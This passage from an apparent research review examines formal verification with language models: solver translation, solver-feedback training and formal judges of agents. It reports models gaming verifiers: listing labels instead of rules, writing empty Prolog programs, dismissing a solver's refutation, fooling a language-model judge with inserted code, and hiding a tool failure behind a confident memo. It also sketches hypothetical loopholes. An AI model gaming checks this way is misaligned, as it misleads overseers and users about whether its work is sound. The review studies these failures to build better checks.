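With formulas from two of the models, Z3 scored below the 48% it would get by always answering "neither". Faulty code caused much of this poor performance. Without the translations Z3 couldn't use, its accuracy with DeepSeek's formulas rises to about 59%. The Claude result is uncertain because an accuracy of 74.5% implies mistakes in 25.5% of cases, but the paper's breakdown of Z3's mistakes adds up to only 12%.

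Z3 also returned wrong verdicts because the formulas lacked an assumption or contained an invented one. The translation of a clause about returning materials on request, for example, added permissions and obligations that weren't in the contract.

The higher scores for models that classified the formulas themselves are partly misleading. The models were prompted to classify the formulas by running the solver, but they often reported a verdict that the solver didn't produce. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable translations lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Such a verdict may be correct, but no proof supports it. Developers can avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the solver and display its output directly.

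### Is perfect translation possible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

Their example is a textbook whose author picks an equation containing a number $n$ and some unknowns. The author defines $n^*$ as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The book then sets $r = 1/(n^*+1)$ and remarks that

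$$(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$$

If the equation is $2x = n$, it has a solution for $n = 0$ but not for $n = 1$. So $n^* = 1$ and $r = 1/2$, and the remark is true. If the equation is $x + y = n$, it always has a solution, because $x$ can be $n$ and $y$ can be 0. Then $n^*$ doesn't exist, and $r$ isn't a number. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in this case, so it has to determine whether $n^*$ exists.

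With nine or more unknowns, no program can always do this. For every program, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution for exactly those values of $n$ on which the program stops. So $n^*$ exists only if the program runs forever on some input. Even a device that solved the halting problem wouldn't be enough. We could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method would work either, and that more complicated definitions make the problem harder without limit.

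The proof assumes that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with "this statement cannot be translated", and must never be wrong. The result does not apply to a translator that may also answer "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept that translators will often have to give that answer, and Amazon's service already does something similar when its translations disagree.

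A translator also probably doesn't need to know whether $n^*$ exists. Someone can translate "the largest prime number is odd" into French without knowing that there is no largest prime. In Lean, a translator could write "if $n^*$ exists, then the equation for $r$ holds" and leave the author to prove that it exists. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author made the claim without an "if", so this is a different statement. But then the hard part is checking the author's mathematics, not translating the language. The theorem also concerns an infinite family of equations, so we can't infer from it how often a model will mistranslate a baggage rule.

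Their practical examples are more worrying. Lean's mathematical library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A model that uses this function for $x + y = n$ gets $n^* = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean accepts the remark about a number that doesn't exist. Similarly, if a model mistranslates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" by writing "prime" instead of "odd", Lean will accept a proof of the mistranslated statement, since there are also infinitely many primes.

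Other models may miss such errors when they check the translations. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as translated. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who couldn't find any of these translated statements without a fatal error.

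### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as both a paper and a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they differ.

One lemma in the paper controls $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires $m+5$. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms shrink like $1/k^3$ in the paper and like $1/k^4$ in Lean, and the faster decrease requires the extra derivative. The two versions also give different bounds for a quantity involving pressure, with substantially different proofs, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

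None of this casts doubt on the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Lean accepted the whole proof, so the estimates it used were strong enough. But the Lean check isn't evidence for the paper's stronger lemma, which human referees still need to examine. (Whether the theorem is the one that people wanted proved, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, discusses, is a separate question.)

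Such differences are likely whenever software keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but it could mislead a student who wants to know whether the original proof works.

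### Where the inconsistency goes

A solver applies a baggage rule the same way to every suitcase and draws only conclusions that its formulas entail. Any remaining inconsistency between answers must come from the translation.

Nair and colleagues measured how much inconsistency remains by rewriting each question in six ways, for example by making it longer, more cheerful or more frustrated. The rewriting lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on baggage fees from 100% to 98% when the model only filled in a form, and from 38% to 27% when it had the policy in its prompt. Every step after the form is deterministic, so two customers with the same bags can get different fees only if the model fills in their forms differently.

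An error in the shared rules, by contrast, produces consistent wrong answers. A faulty tax program, for example, gives the same wrong answer to everyone with the same finances, so comparing their answers won't expose the error. But the error is in a file that an expert can read, and one correction fixes it for everybody.

Experts may still disagree about what the file should contain. The two people who labelled contract clauses for Wang and colleagues disagreed in 19% of cases, mostly about whether a statement was entailed or needed a further assumption. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its verdict and show them to a lawyer. For the clause about confidential information, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

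## Training a model with solver feedback

In the systems described so far, the solver works outside the model, deriving the answer or checking it afterwards. Cao and colleagues instead train a model to write small formal checks in the middle of its reasoning and continue from the results.

### A step, its formal version and a result

They extend the usual chain of reasoning steps so that it runs

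$$s_1 \to f_1 \to v_1 \to s_2 \to f_2 \to v_2 \to \cdots$$

Here $s_i$ is a step in ordinary language, $f_i$ is a program that expresses it formally, and $v_i$ is the program's output. The model writes the step and the program. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

One example is an economics question about a straight-line demand curve, on which buyers want less as the price rises. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. The question is whether elasticity rises or falls as the price goes up, and Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered that it falls.

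With formal checks, the reasoning starts by calculating elasticity on one demand curve. If the quantity is 100 minus the price, elasticity is 10/90 ≈ 0.11 at a price of 10 and 90/10 = 9 at a price of 90. The next program uses Z3 to search for a counterexample on any straight demand curve, meaning two points where the price goes up but elasticity doesn't. Z3 returns "unsat", so there is no counterexample, and elasticity rises with price on every such curve, not just at the points calculated.

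The model checks only some steps this way. In an earlier version, each part of the reasoning had to end with a verdict like "proved" or "disproved", and the mathematics scores fell. The model would guess the sum of two numbers and use Z3 to confirm it, instead of adding them. Cao and colleagues then made the checks optional and let the model run ordinary calculations too.

### Building the training examples

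DeepSeek-R1 wrote 84,641 chains of reasoning. Removing problems that were trivially easy or that the model never solved left 19,543 chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then split each chain into parts, wrote a program for each part, and predicted what the program would print. Software ran the programs and compared the results with the predictions. After this check and the removal of duplicates, 14,117 examples remained.

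Cao and colleagues analysed 9,162 of the chains in more detail. In about 60% of them, every prediction was exactly right. A second model checked the other 3,706 and accepted 2,306 in which the predictions differed from the actual output only in harmless ways, such as capital letters or rounding. A model rewrote the reasoning in these chains to fit the actual output, and the researchers discarded the remaining 1,400.

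This process makes the text agree with the program's output, but it doesn't guarantee that the program expresses the step. If Claude wrote a program that tested the wrong formula and correctly predicted that it would print "proved", the example would pass.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,525 harder problems, which DeepSeek-R1 had solved less than half the time.

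### What the reward measures

Responses with serious faults, like endless repetition, receive a fixed penalty. For all others, the reward is the sum of two parts:

$$R_{\text{struct}} = \alpha - \lambda_{\text{tag}} N_{\text{undef}} - \lambda_{\text{call}} \max(N_{\text{call}} - N_{\max},\, 0)$$

$$R_{\text{logic}} = \begin{cases} W - \lambda_{\text{len}}\, \Delta_{\text{len}} & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ -W & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

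The first part is a bonus $\alpha$ minus penalties for undefined formatting tags and for running programs more than $N_{\max}$ times. The second part depends on the final answer and is reduced if that answer differs in length from the reference answer.

No term in the reward includes the solver's verdicts $v_i$, even though Cao and colleagues call the second part the "logical correctness reward". Suppose two responses to the pizza problem each call Z3 once and answer 48. In one, Z3 confirms that 2 × 16 = 32. In the other, it refutes 2 × 16 = 30 and the model ignores the result. If the format is the same, both earn the same reward, and so does a response that never calls Z3. During the first 40 training steps, the average number of checks fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Cao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, which may be right, but the reward did not directly encourage more checks.

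They also write that formal verification provides "more stable and reliable reward signals", but verification can affect the reward only indirectly, by helping the model reach the right answer. A language model called CompassVerifier-7B, not a formal verifier, judges the answers, because fixed rules couldn't do so in all the subjects.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Cao and colleagues compared their models with "natural" ones, trained on the same data without the formal parts. The table gives average accuracy on all six benchmarks, then accuracy on a mathematics competition and a logic benchmark. All the models are based on Qwen2.5-7B:

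| Model | Average | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | KOR-Bench (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen's own Instruct version | 43.7 | 9.4 | 40.2 |
| Natural, fine-tuned | 36.3 | 8.5 | 30.4 |
| Natural, after reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 4.8 | 35.7 |
| Formal, fine-tuned | 49.8 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Formal, after reinforcement learning | 51.9 | 20.8 | 51.0 |
| Formal, reinforcement learning only | 42.7 | 10.2 | 48.0 |
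| SimpleTIR (runs code, trained for mathematics) | 49.4 | 41.0 | 37.0 |

The formal model finished 14.9 points ahead of the natural one, and most of the gap was already there after fine-tuning. But the natural models are a weak comparison. They scored lower than the publicly available Instruct version, which the formal model beat by 8.2 points. On MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, their training lowered accuracy from the base model's 60.2 to 54.4.

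The 10.4% improvement in the abstract is relative to RLPR, a model without tools that averaged 47.0. The improvement over SimpleTIR is only about 5%.

Unlike the natural models, the formal ones can also run code. A model that can multiply large numbers with a program will make fewer mistakes even if it never checks its logic. SimpleTIR, which uses code mainly for calculation, did nearly twice as well as the formal model on AIME 2024. The formal model did much better on KOR-Bench, which suggests that its training helped with logic, although the two models also learned from different problems.

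Symbolic and logical tools accounted for 62.5% of the formal model's calls, compared with 42.5% of SimpleTIR's. But this category includes SymPy, an algebra program that can solve an equation as well as check a claim, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the 14.9 points comes from formal verification. A better test would be to train another model on the same problems with code for calculation but no logical checks.

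### Did the reasoning become sounder?

In the measurement that motivated the method, the solver disproved 39.3% of steps in chains with correct answers and 52.4% in the others. This difference probably isn't pure noise, which would affect both groups equally. But a correct step is also marked "disproved" if the model translates it wrongly, and some "disproved" steps may only be unsupported, like "Diana scores higher than Bob". The finding is good evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound steps, but 39.3% may overstate how many steps were false.

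The paper doesn't report the same percentage for the trained model. Instead, it used a language model to label the checks from the reinforcement learning stage. The share labelled "satisfiable" rose from 14.7% at training step 20 to 16.9% at step 40 and 17.0% at step 60. The paper describes the reasoning steps with this label as formally proven correct, but "satisfiable" means only that the premises don't rule a statement out. In the economics example, the proof succeeded because Z3 returned "unsat". If a model wrote more proofs of that kind, its "satisfiable" share could therefore fall while its reasoning improved.

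The model can also disregard a verdict. One problem asks for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. A model from the earlier version, which had compulsory checks, proposed 81, which isn't a cube. Its program printed "DISPROVED: The reasoning contains a logical error". The model then wrote that the check had only seemed to find an error and "confirmed that 81 works perfectly".

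The check itself was faulty too. It asked Z3 whether some whole number $k$ satisfies

$$3 \times 27^3 = (3k)^3$$

which has nothing to do with whether 81 is a cube. The verdict was "disproved" because this unrelated equation has no solution. The model had written the formula, the program and the words that the program would print for each result, so a different mistake could just as easily have produced "proved".

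Cao and colleagues present this as a problem with compulsory checks, and making the checks optional did improve the mathematics scores. But the later reward does not penalise a model for explaining away the solver's verdict if the model's answer is right.

The six benchmarks compare only final answers, so they can't detect unsound reasoning and don't measure reward hacking in Cao and colleagues' sense. Reward hacking may have increased, decreased or stayed the same as accuracy rose.

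### Other ways of checking steps

Training on feedback from symbolic tools is an older idea. In *RLSF*, Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) trained models to translate program descriptions into C++, using a compiler to find syntax errors. If a program didn't compile, tokens in faulty lines earned 0 and all other tokens earned 1, so the reward showed where the mistakes were. If it compiled, every token earned 1 plus the fraction of tests it passed. This feedback improved the functional correctness of code from CodeGemma-2b, a small coding model, by 31.43% over ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike in Cao and colleagues' method, the tool's output determined the reward.

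A compiler can check a line of C++ directly, but a reasoning step in English must first be translated into formal logic, and it often depends on an unstated premise. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model supplies both the translation and the premise. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that he was at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver Z3 then confirms the step. The system reports a step as contradicted if it conflicts with earlier steps or premises, and as ungrounded if the model can't find premises that support it.

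A pass is a useful sign that a chain's answer is correct. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of logic problems, 45.2% of chains passed, and 94.1% of those had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small model to prefer reasoning chains that passed the solver's check to those that failed. The pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 23.2% to 27.8%, but accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.8%. On biomedical questions, the pass rate rose by 3.9 points and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Training on solver feedback can therefore raise the pass rate without making answers much more accurate.

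The added premises are the weak point. For example, "Diana scores higher than Bob" is consistent with the clues in the test-score puzzle, so a model could add it as a premise and then "derive" it, and Z3 would accept the derivation. The only protection is another language model, which can judge whether each premise is reasonable.

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check important steps while a model is solving a mathematics problem. One model translates the step into Lean, and another tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The result (proved, disproved or unresolved) then goes back to the reasoning model. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the 2025 AIME from 15 to 21 of the 30 problems, without any further training. Human experts judged 80% of the translations for AIME problems to be faithful, and 86% for an easier set. In the remaining cases, Lean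 checked a different statement from the one the model had written.

*Safe* (2025) also uses Lean, but only after a solution is complete, to assign each step one of four states. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests on the same AIME problems, using *Safe* to choose among five DeepSeek-V3.2 solutions scored 56.7%, slightly worse than the 60% from taking the most common answer. With OpenAI's o3-mini, *Safe* did better than the majority answer. Checking during the reasoning has the advantage of letting the model change course.

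### Rewarding the verdicts

A solver's verdict can act as a reward in its own right only if the reward formula includes it. The check also has to test whether the premises entail the step, because a step can be compatible with the premises without following from them. Ordinary software should query the solver and read the result, so that the model can't decide what counts as "proved".

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) introduces a reward called PRoSFI. For each step, the model states its conclusion in formal language and lists the premises and earlier steps it used. A prover then checks each step. A response with the right answer earns 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails.

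They compared this with rewarding only the answer, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and a set of hard logic problems. GPT-OSS-120B, another language model, judged whether the reasoning was sound. Subtracting the sound answers from all the correct ones gives the last column:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct with sound reasoning | Correct with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% | 37.0% |
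| Reward for the answer | 91.3% | 22.0% | 69.3% |
| Reward for the answer and verified steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

The last column shows what Cao and colleagues call reward hacking. Rewarding only the answer nearly doubled it, mainly because the model got many more answers right while its reasoning remained poor. Including the verdicts reduced it to 16.9% with no loss of accuracy. This is much better evidence for Cao and colleagues' idea than their own results, although it depends on a language model's judgement of whether the reasoning is sound.

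The task was also unusually well suited to solver feedback. The dataset already contained formal versions of the premises, so the model didn't have to translate them. The researchers left out problems whose answer is "uncertain", like the one about Bob and Diana.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The prover checks only the formal conclusions, which may not cover everything in the English text.

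*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes problems whose premises don't settle whether a statement is true. The model argues separately that the statement is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open, and each argument earns its own reward. Lean checks the proofs in the first two. The third has no proof for Lean to check, so its reward depends on the known answer and on whether the response is consistent. This training improved average accuracy on six logic benchmarks by between 1.83% and 6.39% over the strongest alternatives, depending on the model. A solver could check the third argument in small puzzles. For Bob and Diana, it would only have to find one ordering that fits the premises with Bob ahead and another with Diana ahead.

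### Valid steps that achieve nothing

Rewarding verified steps creates a new loophole, because a step can be valid without being useful. If each valid step earned a point, a model could collect points on the test-score puzzle with a list like this:

1. Alice scores higher than Bob.
2. Bob scores lower than Alice.
3. Alice scores higher than Bob, and Bob scores lower than Alice.

A model rewarded for each valid step can keep adding steps that follow from the premises but make no progress toward the answer. PRoSFI avoids this problem by giving one reward for the whole chain, so extra steps don't increase the reward. But it also gives no credit for a chain that is nearly right. Researchers who want to reward individual steps have to decide which ones count as progress.

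*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang et al., 2026) uses Z3 for this. A step counts as novel if the premises entail it, it doesn't just restate a premise, and neither the puzzle's basic rules nor the earlier steps already entail it. None of the three lines above would qualify, but "Neither Bob nor Charlie has the highest score" would if the model hadn't already derived it.

One training reward combines novel steps with the accuracy of the answer and the consistency of the reasoning, and penalises contradictions. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of a set of logic-grid puzzles. Without the novelty term, the model solved 61.4%, and its successful solutions took about 35 steps instead of 22. Its failed attempts averaged 49 steps instead of 9. Penalising contradictions wasn't enough to keep the reasoning short and useful. The results don't show a model deliberately padding its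 reasoning, because neither version of the reward gave a point for every valid step.

A model could still game the novelty reward by splitting one useful conclusion into several weaker ones. "Bob doesn't have the highest score" and "Charlie doesn't have the highest score" would each count as novel, although a single sentence could make both points. The shorter solutions suggest this wasn't a serious problem in these experiments.

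In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use software that works backwards from the final conclusion to find the steps it depends on. Only those steps share the credit for a correct answer. A solver also checks whether each step's stated premises entail its conclusion, and later steps can rely only on steps that pass. A separate test looks for trivial steps. A valid step that the answer doesn't use can still earn some reward for passing these checks, so the method reduces the incentive to add padding but doesn't remove it.

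All these tests assume that the premises are right. In Ali and colleagues' system, the model being trained writes the formal premises, so it could in principle invent one that makes the later steps easy to prove. Their software lowers the reward if the premises of a logic-grid puzzle contradict each other or allow more than one solution, but an unfaithful translation can still pass this check. A correct translation of the test-score puzzle would fail, because five orderings fit the clues. If the model added the false clue "Bob scores higher than Diana", only one ordering would remain and the translation would pass.

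The logic-grid puzzles were designed to have a single solution, so a clue invented by the model would often lead to a wrong answer and lower its reward. PRoSFI removes any incentive to invent premises by taking them from the dataset, but someone then has to write and check a formal version of every training problem.

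## Whether models game formal verifiers

A logic program can check an answer exactly and still accept a bad one if the check leaves out something that matters. In April 2026, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues published *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, which directly tests whether models exploit such gaps, using puzzles that a logic program marks automatically.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

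In each puzzle, the model reads descriptions of several trains, some going east and some going west, and has to find a rule that separates them. The smallest example has two trains. Train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". In the logic programming language Prolog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", this is:

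`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

The puzzles come from *SLR* (2025), a system for generating logic tasks. To mark an answer, its software adds the answer to the descriptions and runs Prolog. The answer passes if Prolog can derive "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for none of the westbound ones. This answer also passes:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

It only copies the labels from the question. The instructions required a rule "capturing the key underlying relational pattern", but the checker tests only the labels.

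To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, change nothing else, and run the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. If train 0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, the rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it contains nothing about t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails afterwards. The test uses only the model's answer, so outsiders can run it on models whose reasoning is hidden.

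Some shortcuts look more like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has any one of a list of named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. But the model may have put its list in the form of a rule simply because the question asked for one. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

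### Which models took the shortcut

The test had 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. None of the eight models without RLVR took the shortcut. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. In total, the models took the shortcut 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones.

GPT-5-nano alone produced 368 of these shortcuts, but the effect of difficulty remains without it. The other models took about 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half.

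On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, the shortcuts would have badly distorted the scores. The last column adds the other two:

| Model | Answers that survive renaming | Shortcuts | Score without the renaming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The ordinary checker would have ranked these three models in reverse order. GPT-5-nano could rarely find the rule, but it could submit a list of the trains that would pass.

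Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison between models is weaker evidence than this suggests. Two OLMo-3 models were also trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. The larger one wrote more text than GPT-5-mini at high effort, so long reasoning doesn't explain the difference. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training than OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts. That fits the idea that longer training makes the shortcut more likely, but 13 in 1,000 is a small number. The researchers also had to presume which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR.

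### Training with a weak checker and a better one

Helff and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the ordinary checker, while the other earned it only if its answer also worked on the renamed puzzle. The maximum reward was 10.

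With the ordinary checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. The score before renaming then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of why models hack a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. In one, the hacking comes from the base model and RLVR does little to increase it, while in the other, RLVR amplifies it. Helff and colleagues' two copies started out identical, so the base model alone can't explain why only one developed a gap. But the base model may already have listed the trains occasionally, in which case training amplified an existing behavior.

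Prolog checked the answers in both training runs, so a formal verifier didn't prevent reward hacking by itself. The hacking stopped when the researchers added a requirement to the ordinary checker. They trained only one small model with each checker, on one kind of puzzle, so the results could differ for larger models or other subjects.

The renaming checker can also be gamed, because it changes the names of the trains but not their features. A model could describe the eastbound trains one at a time: "a train goes east if it has a long red car, or two short blue cars, or a green car behind a white one". Such a rule can pass the renaming check and still be useless for predicting where a new train will go. The experiment would not detect it, because both checkers would accept it and the gap between them would stay at zero. Developers could catch it by testing each rule on trains the model hasn't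 seen, or by limiting the rule's length.

### A Prolog program with nothing in it

A model can also use a formal tool but do all the reasoning itself. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems by writing Prolog programs. They wanted the reasoning to be in the program so that a person could audit it.

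The pizza problem, with two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, shows what they were hoping for. A program that does the reasoning might be:

`slices(large, 16). slices(small, 8). solve(X) :- slices(large, L), slices(small, S), {X = 2*L + 2*S}.`

But the model could also work out in English that the large pizzas have 32 slices and the small ones 16, and then write:

`solve(X) :- {X = 32 + 16}.`

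Both programs return 48. The simplest reward in the study depended on the answer, the format and the presence of typical Prolog syntax, so a model had little reason to write the longer program. In the most accurate set-up, the model solved 89.87% of 375 problems, but only 1.60% of its programs had real symbolic structure. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking.

### Does structure cost accuracy?

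Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can audit. Their own results suggest that the cost depends mainly on the prompt. The table compares the simplest reward with their fullest one, which adds a reward for structure. The model had up to 20 tries at each problem, and the software took the first program that returned a number, whether or not the number was right:

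| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy, simplest reward | Structure, simplest reward | Accuracy, fullest reward | Structure, fullest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review of the reasoning before writing code | 88.53% | 1.33% | 87.73% | 91.47% |
| Numbered steps and a fixed code layout | 89.87% | 1.60% | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| A named fact for every number | 66.93% | 94.67% | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| Only brief reasoning and an answer | 85.33% | 0.27% | 82.93% | 0.00% |

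With the self-review prompt, rewarding structure raised the structure score from 1.33% to 91.47% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or three problems out of 375. With the numbered-steps prompt, accuracy fell by about 6 points, and by 21 points when the model had only one try. The prompt that required a named fact for every number gave low accuracy under both rewards, so the structure reward can't be the main reason for its poor results.

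The 91.47% needs some caution too. A program counts as structured if it defines at least one relation besides `solve` and contains at least one arithmetic constraint in braces. This program would qualify:

`topic(pizza). solve(X) :- topic(pizza), {X = 32 + 16}.`

The added relation contributes nothing to the reasoning, which is still in English. The fullest reward also lists the analysis program that produces the structure score, so the model may have been trained on the test later used to evaluate it. A separate score for the programs' similarity to reference solutions rose much less, from 2.93 to 26.13 out of 100. Different variable names could explain part of the gap between the two increases. Finding out how many programs contain the reasoning would require reading them.

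A stricter definition of structure doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model attempt problems with Z3. They kept an attempt as an example for other models to imitate only if its answer was right and it included a working, non-trivial solver program that represented the actual question. Attempts with the right answer but weak use of the solver served as examples of what to avoid.

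After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. Its solver calls fell from 4.10 to 2.52 per attempt. These figures compare the model with the same model before the training, so they don't show how much it would have gained from imitating correct answers without the extra conditions.

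### Checking the formula as well as the answer

If developers already have a correct formula for each training problem, they can compare the model's formula with it. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) does this with puzzles that other researchers generated from known formulas. The solver Z3 then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

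The model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for an equivalent formula, 0.1 for the right answer format, and 0.1 for a program that runs with the required solver. A model that reaches the correct answer by reasoning in English and attaches an irrelevant but working program would therefore get 1.2 points instead of 2.2.

That removes most of the incentive to write an empty program, but it leaves a loophole. Each puzzle asks whether all its constraints can be true together. If they can't, the correct formula is false in every situation, and so is "A and not A", which makes the two equivalent. A model that had worked out the answer in English could write this contradiction and collect the full 2.2 points. The loophole is hypothetical, and developers could close it by comparing the constraints one at a time.

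### A formal judge for agents

For most agent work, nobody has a correct formula to compare with. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues argue in *FORMALJUDGE* (February 2026) that formal methods can still help. Their system judges the record of an agent's actions. A language model breaks the user's request into small conditions and finds the relevant facts in the record. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then combines the facts using the Z3 solver.

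In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for \$800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a \$450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a \$300 hotel stay from March 15. The total of \$750 is within the budget. The other condition is

$$\text{flight booked} \Rightarrow \text{check-in date} \ge \text{arrival date}$$

This is false, so the system correctly rejects the booking. But the condition isn't quite what the user asked for. A hotel stay starting on March 20 would satisfy it and leave the traveller without a room for four nights.

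Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges on three benchmarks, with agents based on seven models. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent more than 90% of the time. Judges that simply read the whole record did worse as the agents got larger.

In the published results, averaged across the seven agents, FormalJudge beat a plain language-model judge by about 28 percentage points on deception, 16 on safety and 9 on everyday tasks like ordering food. The alternatives also included judges that wrote Python scripts. FormalJudge's average advantage over the best alternative for each agent was about 10 points across the three benchmarks.

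In one of the deception tests, the agent's software failed to open a PDF about media ethics. The agent wrote a confident memo about the document anyway, without mentioning the failure. The plain judge called this honest. FormalJudge asked a language model separate questions about what had happened and applied the rule

$$\text{deceptive} = \text{tool error} \wedge \text{substantive answer} \wedge \neg\,\text{disclosed}$$

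where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". All three parts were true, so it classified the memo as deceptive.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from formal verification. Once the three facts are settled, one line of Python would give the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues also created the deceptive cases by breaking the tools, and counted an agent as deceptive if it gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. FormalJudge's rule contains this definition, whereas the plain judge was told only to decide between "honest" and "deceptive". Most of the gain could come from splitting the judgement into small questions and combining the answers with a fixed rule.

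The reference labels in the other two benchmarks came largely from frontier language models, so a high score means agreement with those models, which may make some of the same mistakes as FormalJudge.

### Who writes the judge's conditions?

In the safety tests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the conditions and the Dafny code. For deception, the system used a fixed list of 15 yes-or-no questions. Ordinary software reads facts like prices directly from the record where it can, and a language model supplies the rest. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from the language models, either in breaking down the request or extracting the facts.

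The agents weren't trained against FormalJudge. In the closest test, they received its feedback, including the Dafny specification and the conditions they had violated, and tried again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, and Qwen-7B's rose from 30.8% to 49.4%. The agents may have understood what they had done wrong, or they may have learned to satisfy the conditions they had been shown. The procedure also used a separate safety model to decide whether an attempt passed, which gives some protection against the second possibility.

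Zhou and colleagues argue that the system is immune to persuasion because Dafny receives only facts, never the agent's explanations. But a language model has to read the agent's output to decide, for example, whether the agent disclosed a problem, and the agent might be able to influence that decision.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent learned to game its verifier during training. The verifier used a language-model judge for some of its checks, and the agent got the judge to accept wrong outputs by inserting increasingly complicated strings of code into them. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this. FormalJudge's questions are narrower, which may make them harder to exploit, but only training agents against FormalJudge could show whether they are.

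### Looking for loopholes before training

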